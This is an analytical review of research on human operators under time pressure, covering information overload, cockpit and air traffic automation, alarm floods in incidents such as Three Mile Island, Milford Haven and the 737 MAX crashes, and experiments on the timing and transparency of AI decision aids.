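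José Kerstholt (1994) asked participants to look after a simulated athlete whose fitness could start to fall during a race. They could request information about the cause before choosing a treatment, or try a treatment at once. Requests took time, during which fitness kept falling. When it fell faster, participants worked faster, but most still asked for information first, even where immediate treatment would have worked better. They chose to spend the time because they wanted to be sure, which would be sensible in a slower process.

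In experiments with simulated forest fires, Mary Omodei and colleagues (2005) found that people given more resources could perform worse. They attributed this to a bias towards using every available resource, including information, even when there is more than a person can handle. If they are right, calling information optional does not make it harmless, because busy operators will still feel that they ought to look at it.

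Laura Marusich and colleagues (2016) varied the amount of information in a simulated military command task. All of it was relevant, so the results are hard to blame on irrelevant data. More information did not improve the performance of individuals or of pairs of people with different roles, though the results do not show that it made performance worse. The pairs who received more information reported less awareness of the situation and less trust in each other.

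An operator who has to decide within a minute should be more exposed to these effects than one who has an hour. Still, participants in such experiments have usually known the task for a few hours at most, so an experienced fire commander may be better than they are at ignoring a report.

### Sixteen air traffic controllers

Willems and Heiney ran a simulation for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) with 16 certified controllers from centres that handle aircraft between airports. The controllers worked in pairs and took turns as the radar controller, who directs the aircraft, and the data controller, who assists and plans ahead.

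The pairs handled light and heavy traffic with three levels of support. At the lowest level, they had paper strips with the details of each flight. At the middle level, they had electronic strips that indicated possible conflicts between aircraft. At the highest, they had a tool that predicted conflicts and let them try out a route change before ordering it. Each controller rated their current workload from 1 to 10 every three minutes, so quiet and busy periods were rated separately. After each run, they also answered a separate question about how hard they had worked.

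| Measure | Heavy traffic compared with light | More automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the ratings during a run | Clearly higher | No significant difference, but a slight upward trend |
| Highest rating during a run | Clearly higher | Higher with full than with limited automation; neither differed significantly from none |
| "How hard were you working?" | No significant difference in the whole group | Higher with full automation than with none |

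Willems and Heiney state without qualification in their abstract that more automation increased workload, but their detailed results are less decisive. Both significant effects of automation only just passed the usual 5% test (the reported statistics imply probabilities of about 4.5% and 4.3%), and they tested many other measures, so one or two such results could be due to chance. For the highest ratings, the difference between the full tool and no tool, which is the comparison that matters most, was not significant. Answers to the question about hard work did differ significantly between those two conditions, but in the whole group they did not differ significantly between heavy and light traffic, which makes the question a doubtful measure of workload.

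The controllers' behaviour fits the argument better than their ratings do. In heavy traffic, radar controllers needed immediate help, and their assistants had to choose between giving it and using the tool to plan ahead. Willems and Heiney saw the assistants leave the tool unused. The assistants also trusted it least in heavy traffic, although its calculations had not changed. The tool was thus most useful when they had time for it, as they did in light traffic with full automation, when they worked out detailed plans and discussed them at length with the controllers of the next sector.

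None of the controllers had used the tool before, and they had only a few days of training and practice. Willems and Heiney acknowledge that the extra effort might disappear once the controllers became experts. Where the expert observers saw a difference in performance, controllers worked better with more automation. The higher workload may be acceptable for that benefit if controllers still have capacity to spare, and their average workload ratings with full automation were only moderate.

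### Lower workload on average, and at the peak

An airline executive could reply that automation has been a success. *Automation Promises and Concerns for Three Levels of Automation* (1995), a survey of pilots of highly automated airliners, describes it as generally accepted that automation has made flying safer and cheaper. Mitchell, Vermeulen and Naidoo (2009) compared pilot surveys from 1991, 2001 and 2008 and found that pilots viewed the glass cockpit positively overall, though some caution persisted. If the argument were right about how much work the machines create, one might expect pilots to like them less.

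Part of the answer is that average workload can fall while peak workload rises, as in the two-hour flight above. Accident totals can mislead in a similar way. Suppose automation prevents eight of every ten accidents and causes one new one. There are now three accidents instead of ten, but one of the three involves automation, so an investigator who reads only accident reports will see a serious problem while an insurer who counts claims will see a large improvement.

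This does not refute Roscoe's evidence, which comes mostly from the busy parts of flights: take-offs, climbs, approaches and landings. From 1984, Britannia Airways compared its new Boeing 767s with its older 737s. Pilots and an observer in the cockpit rated workload on a ten-point scale, and the researchers recorded the pilots' heart rates. Twelve pilots flew the 737 and later, after some experience, the 767. The data covered 73 flights, and workload in the 767 was almost always noticeably lower. Roscoe also interviewed 12 first officers who had gone back to the 737 on promotion to captain, and they found it consistently harder work.

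Britannia's findings show that automation does not always move work to the busiest minutes, but its pilots were experienced on the 767 by then. Of 37 pilots whom Roscoe interviewed, 32 said that the 767 had often been more work than the 737 at first, particularly just before and during departure. After about six months this became unusual. According to the FAA's review of cockpit automation, as reported by the aviation journalist Learmount, pilots needed about a year of airline flying to become competent. A new aid may therefore be clumsy at first but help the same users a year later. In a field where software changes every few months, operators may not have that long to adjust.

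Compared with a 737, some of the work had also moved from the flying pilot to the other pilot. When the flying pilot followed guidance from the computer during a departure, the other pilot had to keep entering new selections. Ratings from the flying pilot alone would not have shown this extra work.

The study provides less evidence about emergencies. Seven pilots had flown simulated failures in the 767 when Roscoe wrote. He judged it extremely unlikely that an emergency would overload two well-trained pilots who followed good procedures. During an engine fire on take-off, the ratings peaked at 5.5 for the flying pilot and 6.5 for the other. A rating of 6 or 7 on the scale he used means little spare capacity, so a few extra messages could matter then. Because the simulations did not include the 737, they cannot show whether automation had raised or lowered that peak. Roscoe considered the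 Britannia data insufficient for firm conclusions.

### Who studies which systems

Field researchers tend to study systems that are giving trouble. They are unlikely to observe 22 operations to study a monitor that anaesthetists stop noticing after a week. In *Behind Human Error*, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) acknowledge that researchers in this area all have goals that influence what they see. David Woods is also an author of the heart surgery study and of the work on flight management computers and the escalation principle, so the findings do not independently confirm one another, although they come from different settings.

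The evidence on the other side has its own bias. Roscoe worked for an airline that had bought the 767, and pilots who fly a new aircraft successfully may forget how much trouble it gave them. Neither group measured how many seconds each message took and how many it saved, in quiet and busy periods. Until someone does, field studies can show that clumsy automation exists but not how common it is among the aids people use.

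## Alarm floods

An alarm is a signal, usually a sound with a flashing message, that an operator needs to act on a problem. *Lead process safety metrics*, from the Institution of Chemical Engineers, defines an alarm flood as a period when alarms arrive faster than the operator can effectively manage them, for example more than ten in ten minutes. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

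### How one fault sets off many alarms

A typical alarm compares one measurement with one threshold. If the pump that feeds a tank stops, the flow and pressure after the pump fall, the tank level falls, the level in the vessel before the pump rises, and a heater beyond the tank gets too hot because less liquid passes through it. If each of these five variables has two sensors, each with a warning threshold and a more urgent one, the stopped pump can set off 20 alarms. All 20 are correct, but the operator mainly needs to know that the pump has stopped.

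Designers usually choose alarms one at a time. In a safety review, someone asks what would happen if the level in a tank got too high, and adding an alarm is an easy answer, especially in a computerised control room, where it needs no new wiring or panel space. The reviewers seldom ask how many other alarms would sound in the same minute. Many alarms also make sense only in normal running. Low flow through a pump is a problem when the pump should be working, but it is expected after a shutdown.

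The rate of alarms depends on the speed of the process. Suppose an exponentially growing disturbance sets off 40 alarms, with thresholds spread between 5% and 50% of the safety margin. The disturbance takes 2.3 time constants to grow from the lowest threshold to the highest. With a time constant of ten minutes, the alarms arrive over 23 minutes, at about 1.7 a minute, compared with about 17 a minute when the time constant is one minute.

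A single bad sensor can also cause a flood. A measurement that hovers near its alarm threshold may cross it repeatedly because of small fluctuations. An alarm that "chatters" like this every two seconds goes off 300 times in ten minutes. The usual fix is to clear the alarm only after the measurement has moved some distance back from the threshold.

### The recommended rates

Most plants take their limits from three documents. EEMUA 191 is an industry guide, now in its fourth edition as *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 is an American standard, and IEC 62682 is its international counterpart, with similar figures. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering notes that plants often copy their targets directly from these documents. The rates below come from Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* and two articles by the control-system maker Emerson, *Make some alarming moves* and *Alarm management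 by numbers*.

| Measure, for one operator | Limit or target | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Average in steady running | No more than 1 in ten minutes | EEMUA 191 |
| Average very likely to be acceptable | 1 in ten minutes | ISA-18.2 |
| Highest manageable average | 2 in ten minutes | ISA-18.2 |
| First ten minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 | EEMUA 191 |
| Share of time in flood | Less than 1% | Typical plant target |
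| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Typical plant target |

These limits seem to rest more on surveys and engineering judgement than on experiments. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) compared 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals with EEMUA's figures. During normal operation, about a third averaged less than one alarm in ten minutes, and about a quarter averaged one or two. These results are good evidence that plants can meet the limit, but they don't show that operators at the other consoles performed worse.

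Arithmetic partly supports the limits. If an alarm takes five minutes to investigate and correct, one alarm in ten minutes keeps the operator busy half the time, and two take up all of it. But if each alarm takes 30 seconds, ten alarms in ten minutes take up only half the time. The right limit therefore depends on how much work each alarm requires, which a count of alarms does not measure.

Averages can also hide floods. In an example from Chemical Engineering, alarms averaged 16.5 an hour, below a common action limit of 18, despite long periods of unacceptable performance. The target of one percent of time in flood still allows about 88 hours a year, so a plant could meet it and have a flood in every serious upset.

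### Three Mile Island

The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began at about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, when pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve that had opened to lower the pressure in the cooling system stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it.

According to the presidential commission that investigated the accident, more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The computer that printed the alarms fell more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed. One operator told the commission that he would have liked to throw away the alarm panel because it gave him no useful information.

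The flood made diagnosis harder, but other information misled the operators. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the electrical signal to close, whether or not it had closed. Another instrument made the cooling system appear too full. Within five minutes the operators had cut back the emergency water, as their training inclined them to do. The valve stayed open until 6:22, when the operators closed a second valve behind it at the suggestion of a supervisor who had recently arrived. By then the top of the core had been without water long enough to suffer severe damage.

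It seems more likely that the early flood of alarms helped the operators settle on a wrong explanation, which they then used to interpret later signs, than that the number of alarms was the whole problem. If it had been, the operators should have recovered after the first burst, since they had more than two hours to do so. The newcomer had not spent two hours working from that explanation and could look at the plant afresh.

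### Milford Haven

On the morning of 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Over four hours later, at 13:23, about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped from a pipe near the flare, where the refinery burned off unwanted gas. The hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British safety regulator, traced the release to a vessel that kept filling with liquid because its outlet valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. About 87% of the alarms on the system were high priority, compared with the 5% that plants now commonly aim for, so priority was almost useless for choosing between them.

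HSE's short summary of the investigation, *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, lists the excessive number of alarms among several failings. The screens also gave no overview of the process, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. An overview comparing the liquid entering the vessel with the liquid leaving it might have revealed the closed valve long before the last 11 minutes. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to look for the fault, but the screen would still have shown the valve as open.

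### Alarms at sea

Lloyd's Register's *Effective alarm management in the maritime industry* (2026) has one of the largest sets of alarm figures for ordinary days rather than accidents, covering more than 40 million alarm events from 11 ships. The data span over 2,000 days, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. Fewer than half of the ships met a benchmark of 30 alarms an hour, which is two and a half times the 12 an hour in Emerson's table. Cruise ships had up to 2,600 alarms a day, and the highest rate was 4,691 in ten minutes, or nearly eight a second.

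These figures do not all measure the same thing. If the 2,000 days are the total for all the ships, 40 million events come to about 20,000 per ship per day, nearly eight times the 2,600 alarms on the worst ship. Most of the events, then, are probably not new alarms and may be records of alarms being cleared or acknowledged. The 2,600 must be a daily average, since the worst ten minutes alone contained more. Nobody could read the peak of eight alarms a second, and it is a poor guide to how many separate problems the crew had, because sixteen sensors chattering every two seconds would be enough to produce it.

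Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) found that logs recorded more alarms than people noticed. Engineering officers estimated 22 alarms an hour on a large cruise ship, but the log averaged 105. While a cruise ship was leaving port, observers noted 42 alarms, and the watchkeeper silenced 34 of them as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The log recorded 106 in the same period. The alarms that the observers did not note had either sounded at the same time as others or come from alarms that the watchkeeper had already silenced.

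Lloyd's Register is a classification society, which checks ships against technical rules. Its *Alarm management* offers shipowners audits of their alarm systems, so Lloyd's Register gains if owners worry about alarms. Eleven ships are also a small sample of the world's fleet. Still, the logs are better evidence than the officers' estimates, which would have made the problem look smaller.

### Several alerts at once on the 737 MAX

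A few alerts can cause trouble if they arrive together and point to different procedures. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On each plane, one of two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false high reading. A new automatic function, MCAS, responded by moving the horizontal tail to push the nose down. The pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds after they released the switches.

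The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, examined how Boeing had judged this hazard. Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted movement of the tail, correct it immediately, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if it continued. It tested pilots' responses in a simulator by moving the tail as MCAS would, so that they felt heavier controls and saw a trim wheel turn and the nose drop. It did not simulate the false sensor reading that could cause these effects.

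In flight, the same false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of an approaching stall, and set off alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The crews therefore had several procedures they could start with. On Lion Air 610, MCAS moved the tail more than 20 times in one six-minute period while the pilots tried to work out what was wrong. The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately accounted for how multiple alerts affect pilots' responses. It compared the accidents with Air France 447, whose crew also failed to connect a series of messages with the right procedure.

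On the flight before flight 610, the same aircraft had the same fault, and a different crew faced similar alerts. That crew noticed the automatic movements, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, so the alerts did not make recovery impossible. But Indonesian investigators later found that a third pilot had been in the cockpit, and the NTSB found that even this crew had not responded as Boeing had assumed. A design that needs a third pilot to notice the cause leaves little margin for an ordinary crew.

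The alerts alone do not explain the Ethiopian accident. The crew apparently identified the procedure and used the cutout switches, but the aircraft was already out of trim and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that the electric trim was later switched on again, after which MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Clearer alerts might have saved the crew time at the start, but they would not have made the aircraft easier to control. The NTSB found a gap in Boeing's assessment, but it worked from preliminary accident reports and did not test crews with and without the extra alerts, so it could not measure how long the alerts delayed the crews.

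### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Fragments cut wiring, fuel and hydraulic lines in the wing. A check captain in the cockpit later recalled 43 messages in the first minute, more than four times the EEMUA limit for the first ten minutes after an upset. The crew spent about 50 minutes working through the messages and landed safely an hour and three quarters after the failure.

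The Qantas crew took 50 minutes to work through 43 messages, or about 70 seconds each. They had that much time because the damaged aircraft was still controllable and had enough height and fuel to circle near the airport. Lion Air's pilots, by contrast, had to correct the tail several times a minute. The Qantas flight also had five pilots in the cockpit, including two check captains, so some could check systems and plan the landing while others flew.

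The design of the display also helped. The Airbus system sorts messages by priority and shows the steps for dealing with them in order, so the crew could work through them one at a time. But the crew still needed time and knowledge to decide which instructions to refuse. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, and the crew decided against it because they rightly doubted that the fuel system was intact.

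The pilots' success shows that a large flood can be manageable when the underlying process is slow and several people share the work. It does not show that an orderly crew can handle any number of messages. The pilots did not know at first that they had so much time, and a fire in the wing could have made spending 50 minutes on checklists fatal.

### Experiments on reducing alarms

Ordinary repairs can eliminate many alarms. Lloyd's Register found that the ten most frequent alarms on a ship accounted for nearly 39% of the total on average. On one cruise ship, engineers and crew focused on these alarms and cut the total by 21% in the first week. The information they gathered led to a further reduction of 27%. Much of the work was routine, such as replacing faulty sensors and correcting valve installations.

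Researchers can only tell whether these reductions helped operators handle faults better by giving operators the same faults with different alarm systems. The most careful such test was John O'Hara and colleagues' (2000) study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, run in a simulator at Halden, Norway. Six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators each completed 16 trials, half with simple scenarios and half with complex ones.

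O'Hara and colleagues showed alarms on fixed tiles, on a mixture of tiles and message lists, or within the process diagrams. They also varied how many alarms the computer removed as redundant, and whether it hid less important alarms or only gave them lower priority. They measured how well the plant ran, how well the crews did their tasks and understood the situation, and how much workload the crews reported.

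Crews performed adequately with all of the designs. The operators had definite opinions about the strengths and weaknesses of each, but no design showed a clear advantage. An earlier experiment at Halden, in the 1980s, also found little benefit from filtering alarms by logical rules.

These null results count against the idea that fewer alarms must improve diagnosis, but less than they seem to, because six crews are too few to detect a modest improvement. Nuclear operators may also depend less on individual alarms than other operators. After Three Mile Island, the industry adopted emergency procedures that have crews check a few vital functions, such as whether water covers the core, without first working out which component failed. A crew following such a procedure can ignore many alarms. A ship's engineer without a comparable procedure might benefit more from a shorter alarm list, but the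 results from the Halden crews cannot show whether this is true.

### When suppression hides the alarm that matters

The main objection to suppression is that a rule written for familiar faults may hide the first sign of an unfamiliar one. A low-flow alarm is normally redundant after a pump has stopped, but if the computer has wrongly recorded the pump as stopped, that alarm may be the only evidence of a blocked pipe. The Maritime Executive's *LR* (2026) reports a warning from Lloyd's Register researchers that removing alarms or changing their settings before repairing the process could mask underlying problems.

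However, operators can also miss a critical alarm in a flood. At Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms in 11 minutes. Suppose that one of the alarms was critical and that together they could deal with two a minute, or 22 in all. If they chose at random, they would have an 8% chance of reaching the critical one. A filter that removed nine in ten of the other alarms would leave about 28 and raise the chance to about 77%. If the filter also wrongly hid the critical alarm one time in 20, the chance would still be about 74%. The filter would have to hide it about nine times in ten to bring the chance back down to 8%.

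This favours suppression too much, because real operators do not choose at random and may recognise a critical alarm by its sound or position. The benefit also disappears when alarms are few. If only 15 arrive in the 11 minutes, the operators can deal with all of them, and a filter that hides one critical alarm in 20 only does harm. Suppression is therefore easiest to defend during floods. But an unfamiliar fault can also cause a flood, and the one-in-20 error rate, which was measured on familiar faults, may then be much too low.

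Crews with no official way to suppress alarms tend to improvise one. Engineers told Lloyd's Register that they commonly silenced a chattering alarm without acknowledging it, but the alarm then cannot sound again if the condition gets worse. This unreviewed workaround carries the same risk as a badly designed filter.

*Principles for alarm systems design*, Norwegian guidance for the petroleum industry, distinguishes between filtering and suppressing alarms. A filtered alarm is unavailable to the operator anywhere in the system, while a suppressed alarm is kept off the main alarm display but remains available elsewhere. An operator can look up a suppressed alarm that turns out to matter, but only if something else gives them a reason to look. The guidance also calls for a small set of "key alarms" that includes every important safety alarm and stays usable during an overload.

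## AI advice and explanations under time pressure

An alarm signals a symptom, and the operator has to diagnose the cause. In the 1980s and early 1990s, engineers tried to automate diagnosis with expert systems, an early form of AI that applied rules collected from specialists. These programs displayed a diagnosis or a recommended action. People were reluctant to act on conclusions they could not follow, so developers added explanations of how the program had reached them.

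Woods and Patterson argue that these explanations failed in changing situations because of their timing. The program displayed a single explanation after it had finished reasoning, when an operator facing a cascade was likely to be busy with several other tasks. It did not adjust for the operator's workload, so a long and unimportant message could interrupt an urgent task. The explanation could also be out of date. If the program took 40 seconds to reason, the operator took 20 seconds to read the result, and a new disturbance occurred every 20 seconds, three more disturbances would have occurred by the time the operator finished reading.

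The explanation was also separate from the other displays. Operators had to look away from the process, compare the program's diagnosis with the current readings and decide whether it still held. They could miss a new event while doing this extra task. Many operators ignored the expert system.

People who solve a problem together usually mention their reasons as they go, so a colleague who has been listening needs little explanation at the end. Developers had mostly tested their programs on problems that did not change, where giving reasons along the way hardly mattered. They also assumed their programs would almost always be right and could work largely on their own.

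Woods and Patterson support this account with case reports rather than an experiment that varied the timing of explanations. Operators may also have ignored the programs because the advice was often wrong or too narrow, and the cases don't show how much this mattered compared with timing.

### State, command and reason

A machine can give an operator a description of the state ("ice on the tailplane"), a command ("raise the flaps") or a reason ("the controls became less effective when the flaps came down"). An operator given a description still has to choose an action, while one given a command only has to carry it out, unless they check it first. A reason gives the operator something to check, which takes time.

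In the earlier example of a growing disturbance, the time required was 90 seconds, including 40 for the diagnosis and 15 for the decision. Suppose that a description or a command takes five seconds to read, and that checking the reason for a command takes 25.

| What the operator acts on | Time required | Smallest time constant (τ) that leaves enough time |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 90 s | 30 s |
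| Description of the state, unchecked | 55 s | 18 s |
| Command, unchecked | 40 s | 13 s |
| Command, after checking the reason | 65 s | 22 s |

If τ is 20 seconds, an operator has time to act on a description or an unchecked command, but not to check a command and then act on it. A description can also be wrong, but an operator who still has to choose the action may notice the error.

A description of the system's state sometimes shows that the operator need not act. *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* describes an experiment with remote operators of an automated vehicle, in which the researchers sometimes removed a visual alert about the system's state. Operators without the alert were more likely to intervene, apparently because they felt pressure to act and had no sign that waiting was acceptable. The researchers had expected them to miss more cases in which the vehicle needed help.

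### The icing experiment

Pilots who encounter ice may have little time to work out where it has formed. Ice on either the wings or the tailplane can cause a stall. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall and raises it to recover from a tailplane stall, so the right response to one can worsen the other.

Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection Under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, tested two kinds of aid with 27 pilots. Nine had a status display that described the icing condition, nine had a command display that recommended actions, and nine had no aid. Each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. The experimenters varied whether the aid was accurate, how familiar the icing condition was, when the ice appeared and whether the autopilot was on.

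Accurate information from either display helped pilots handle the icing better. With inaccurate information, they did worse than pilots who had no aid, especially with the command display and in unfamiliar icing. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable.

Perfect reliability seems too strict a condition for preferring a command display to a status display. As an invented example, suppose that in 100 icing encounters an accurate command display would prevent 20 accidents and an inaccurate one would cause 60, while an accurate status display would prevent 15 and an inaccurate one would cause 30. The command display would then give the better overall result if the aid were right more than 86% of the time. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment could show the direction of the trade-off more reliably than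 its size. The harder problem is that an aid may be right 95% of the time in ordinary icing but much less often in unfamiliar icing, where pilots are also least able to catch its errors.

One remedy is to show the aid's confidence in each recommendation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment in which McGuirl and Sarter gave pilots a continually updated confidence display for icing decisions. These pilots were less likely to accept wrong advice than pilots who knew only the aid's overall reliability. But many rejected all low-confidence advice, a rule that is quick to apply but meant rejecting some correct advice.

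### Experiments with a time limit

Pilots had limited time in all of the icing encounters. Measuring the effect of time pressure itself requires giving people the same task with more and less time. Rieger and Manzey (2022) did this in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, using a luggage-screening task in which participants had either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray image. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and others had an aid of low reliability.

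In the first experiment, participants with an aid saw its advice before they inspected the image. Those with less time did worse, whether or not they had an aid. In the second, participants saw the advice after their own inspection, and time pressure hurt only those who worked without an aid. This suggests that advice protects people from time pressure better when they have already formed a view. But in both experiments, the person and the aid together mostly did worse than the aid would have alone. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations. To do worse than the aid overall, participants must also have rejected correct ones.

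*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues, 2023) also compared advice given before and after a person's own answer, but with a task that took about a minute. Participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. The best medicine scored 1, a correct but inferior one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so it would have averaged 0.70 alone. It also briefly explained its recommendation by giving an intermediate symptom that led to it.

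In the main experiment, 316 people recruited online worked for 20 minutes. Half the conditions had timers, including a 60-second countdown for each alien. Participants could exceed the 60 seconds, but the display turned orange and then red. Those who saw advice only after answering then had a 20-second countdown to reconsider.

| Help | Timers | Average score | Time per alien | Inferior or wrong advice followed |
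|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 0.66 | 86 s | – |
| None | Yes | 0.51 | 44 s | – |
| Advice first | No | 0.77 | 76 s | 41% |
| Advice first | Yes | 0.74 | 41 s | 59% |
| Advice after own answer | No | 0.79 | 79 s | 36% |
| Advice after own answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 s | 44% |

Without timers, the two ways of giving advice did not differ significantly on any of these measures. With timers, people who saw the advice first were faster and followed more bad advice, but scored about the same as people who answered first. At 41 seconds per alien, a participant who saw the advice first could treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and earn about 22 points, compared with about 17 points for one who answered first and 14 for one who got no advice. This ranking could have been different if a wrong medicine had killed the patient.

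An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 participants, had a less clear result. The same people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. When the advice came first, they followed 51% of bad advice without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers noticed that participants kept working fast after the timers were removed, which would have hidden part of the effect, so they put different people in each condition in the later experiment. The continued fast work also suggests that habits formed under time pressure can persist after it eases.

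Participants differed in how much they relied on the AI, and these differences were fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues could predict from behaviour in the first half of a session who would follow more bad advice in the second. The half of participants who followed less bad advice scored higher than the AI alone, with or without timers, but the other half did not reliably do so. In an exploratory analysis, giving this second group the advice after they had answered on their own raised their accuracy on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55% to 70%. An aid could in principle adjust the timing of its advice to each person, but Swaroop and colleagues have not shown that this would work better.

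Time pressure can make people rely on a machine more or less. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) cites an experiment by Rice and Keller in which time pressure increased reliance overall. Swaroop and colleagues, however, cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people first answered alone and then saw the AI's answer. Less time for the first step had mixed effects, while less time for the second usually made people rely on the AI less. When people have little time to reconsider, they seem to keep whichever answer they have first, which is the machine's answer if its advice comes at the start.

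These are fairly gentle tests of time pressure. The alien patients did not get sicker while participants thought, and a wrong prescription did not create more patients. Participants also had all the relevant information on one screen. Operators in a cascade might rely on advice even more because they have less attention to spare, or they might ignore it, as many did with expert systems.

### Showing what the machine is doing

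Since the era of expert systems, researchers have developed displays that show an automated agent's actions, reasons and likely next steps while it works, which they call transparency. These displays should avoid the worst fault of expert systems' explanations, which arrived only at the end, but they also show the operator more information.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on such displays. Only two found higher workload with more transparency, which suggests that extra information doesn't generally burden operators. In one, the sign of higher workload was that people's eyes rested on the displays for longer. In the other, the increase came mainly from answers to a question about physical demand, which the experimenters attributed to the extra text participants had to read.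 Other experiments found no change in workload or a reduction, and several found faster or more accurate decisions.

These results are strong evidence against the general claim that more information from a machine means more work. They are consistent with the narrower claim that a message helps if it saves more time than it takes, and they suggest that well-designed displays often do.

It is less clear whether the same holds in a fast, escalating event, because few of the experiments included one. In six of the 17, participants only watched an automated agent. In another six, they judged its proposals, such as which drone to send on a mission, and the proposal stayed the same while they considered it. Twelve studies used students or other people without expertise in the job. The experiments had from 10 to 176 participants, and a small experiment can easily miss an increase in workload.

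The study closest to a real emergency was by Skraaning and Jamieson, who had licensed operators run a simulated nuclear plant in three experiments. In the first two, the displays showed automatic activity next to the pumps and valves it affected, and some operators also heard spoken messages. When the automation was more transparent, operators responded faster to plant upsets, detected more deviations and found the task less complex. In the second experiment, they also reported understanding the situation better when the messages included the cause of an equipment failure as well as what had failed. These results are good evidence that giving experts reasons can help them as a fault develops.

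The results were worse in the third experiment, where an automated agent started up the whole plant and separate displays showed what it was doing. The displays did not clearly help operators respond to upsets. Operators who had them detected fewer deviations and made fewer checks of the plant, yet reported no higher workload. They may have watched the agent more and the plant less without feeling any busier, so an unchanged workload rating doesn't prove that the added information took no attention away from the plant. The contrast with the first two experiments also supports Woods and Patterson's complaint about explanations that are separated from the operator's other data, although an agent that runs a whole plant differs from ordinary automation in more than its displays.

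Later experiments measured how long people took. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, 131 students each judged 200 recommendations about which of two unmanned vehicles to send on a mission. They had up to 25 seconds for each, and the aid was right 75% of the time. In one block of 100 missions, the display showed how important each aspect of the mission was. In the other, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the aid had factored in and how they would affect each vehicle. With this extra information, students decided more accurately and faster, and reported less workload. Half the students were also given information about the aid's confidence, but this made no overall difference.

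Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in a similar task. Those with 12 seconds used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Greater transparency did not offset the effect of the shorter time, but it improved accuracy, so a transparent aid may still be worth having when time is short.

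Ship's officers, by contrast, needed longer when they saw the machine's reasons. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 navigators to interpret an autonomous collision and grounding avoidance system in 16 traffic situations, with four levels of transparency. More transparency improved the navigators' understanding without raising their workload, but reading the system's reasons made them slower to grasp its decisions and planned actions. Van de Merwe and colleagues therefore advise caution in time-critical uses. The lead author's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, nevertheless treats transparency as a prerequisite for safe supervision. That position is easier to accept for a ship several miles from danger than for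 an aircraft about to stall.

The effects on speed probably differed because the reasons saved work only for the students. The students had to allow for weather and other conditions anyway, and the display had already calculated the effects of those conditions. The navigators had to understand a decision that the system had made, and its reasons gave them more to interpret. This would also explain why an explanation can slow down someone who already knows the answer.

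Greater accuracy can also hide a bias towards agreement, because accuracy improves whether people accept more correct recommendations or reject more incorrect ones. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* notes that the benefit in two earlier experiments came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting incorrect advice. In a third, people with more transparency rejected fewer incorrect recommendations. A display that gives many plausible reasons may persuade people who have not checked them.

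*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) examines whether operators should choose how much of this information they see. Busy operators could then skip the reasons for the advice. But choosing takes a moment, and those who skip the reasons may be the most inclined to accept bad advice.

The aids in the alien and drone experiments gave short, standard explanations at fixed levels of accuracy. Results from these simple displays may not apply to current language models, which can write a fluent paragraph about almost any fault. A paragraph takes longer to read than an icon, and it can sound just as convincing when the diagnosis is wrong as when it is right.

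### The checking dilemma

When an operator has little time, checking advice may use up all of it, but accepting the advice unchecked means acting on any errors it contains. Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) point out that operators may deliberately skip checks to manage their workload. An observer who sees only that the advice went unchecked could mistake this for carelessness.

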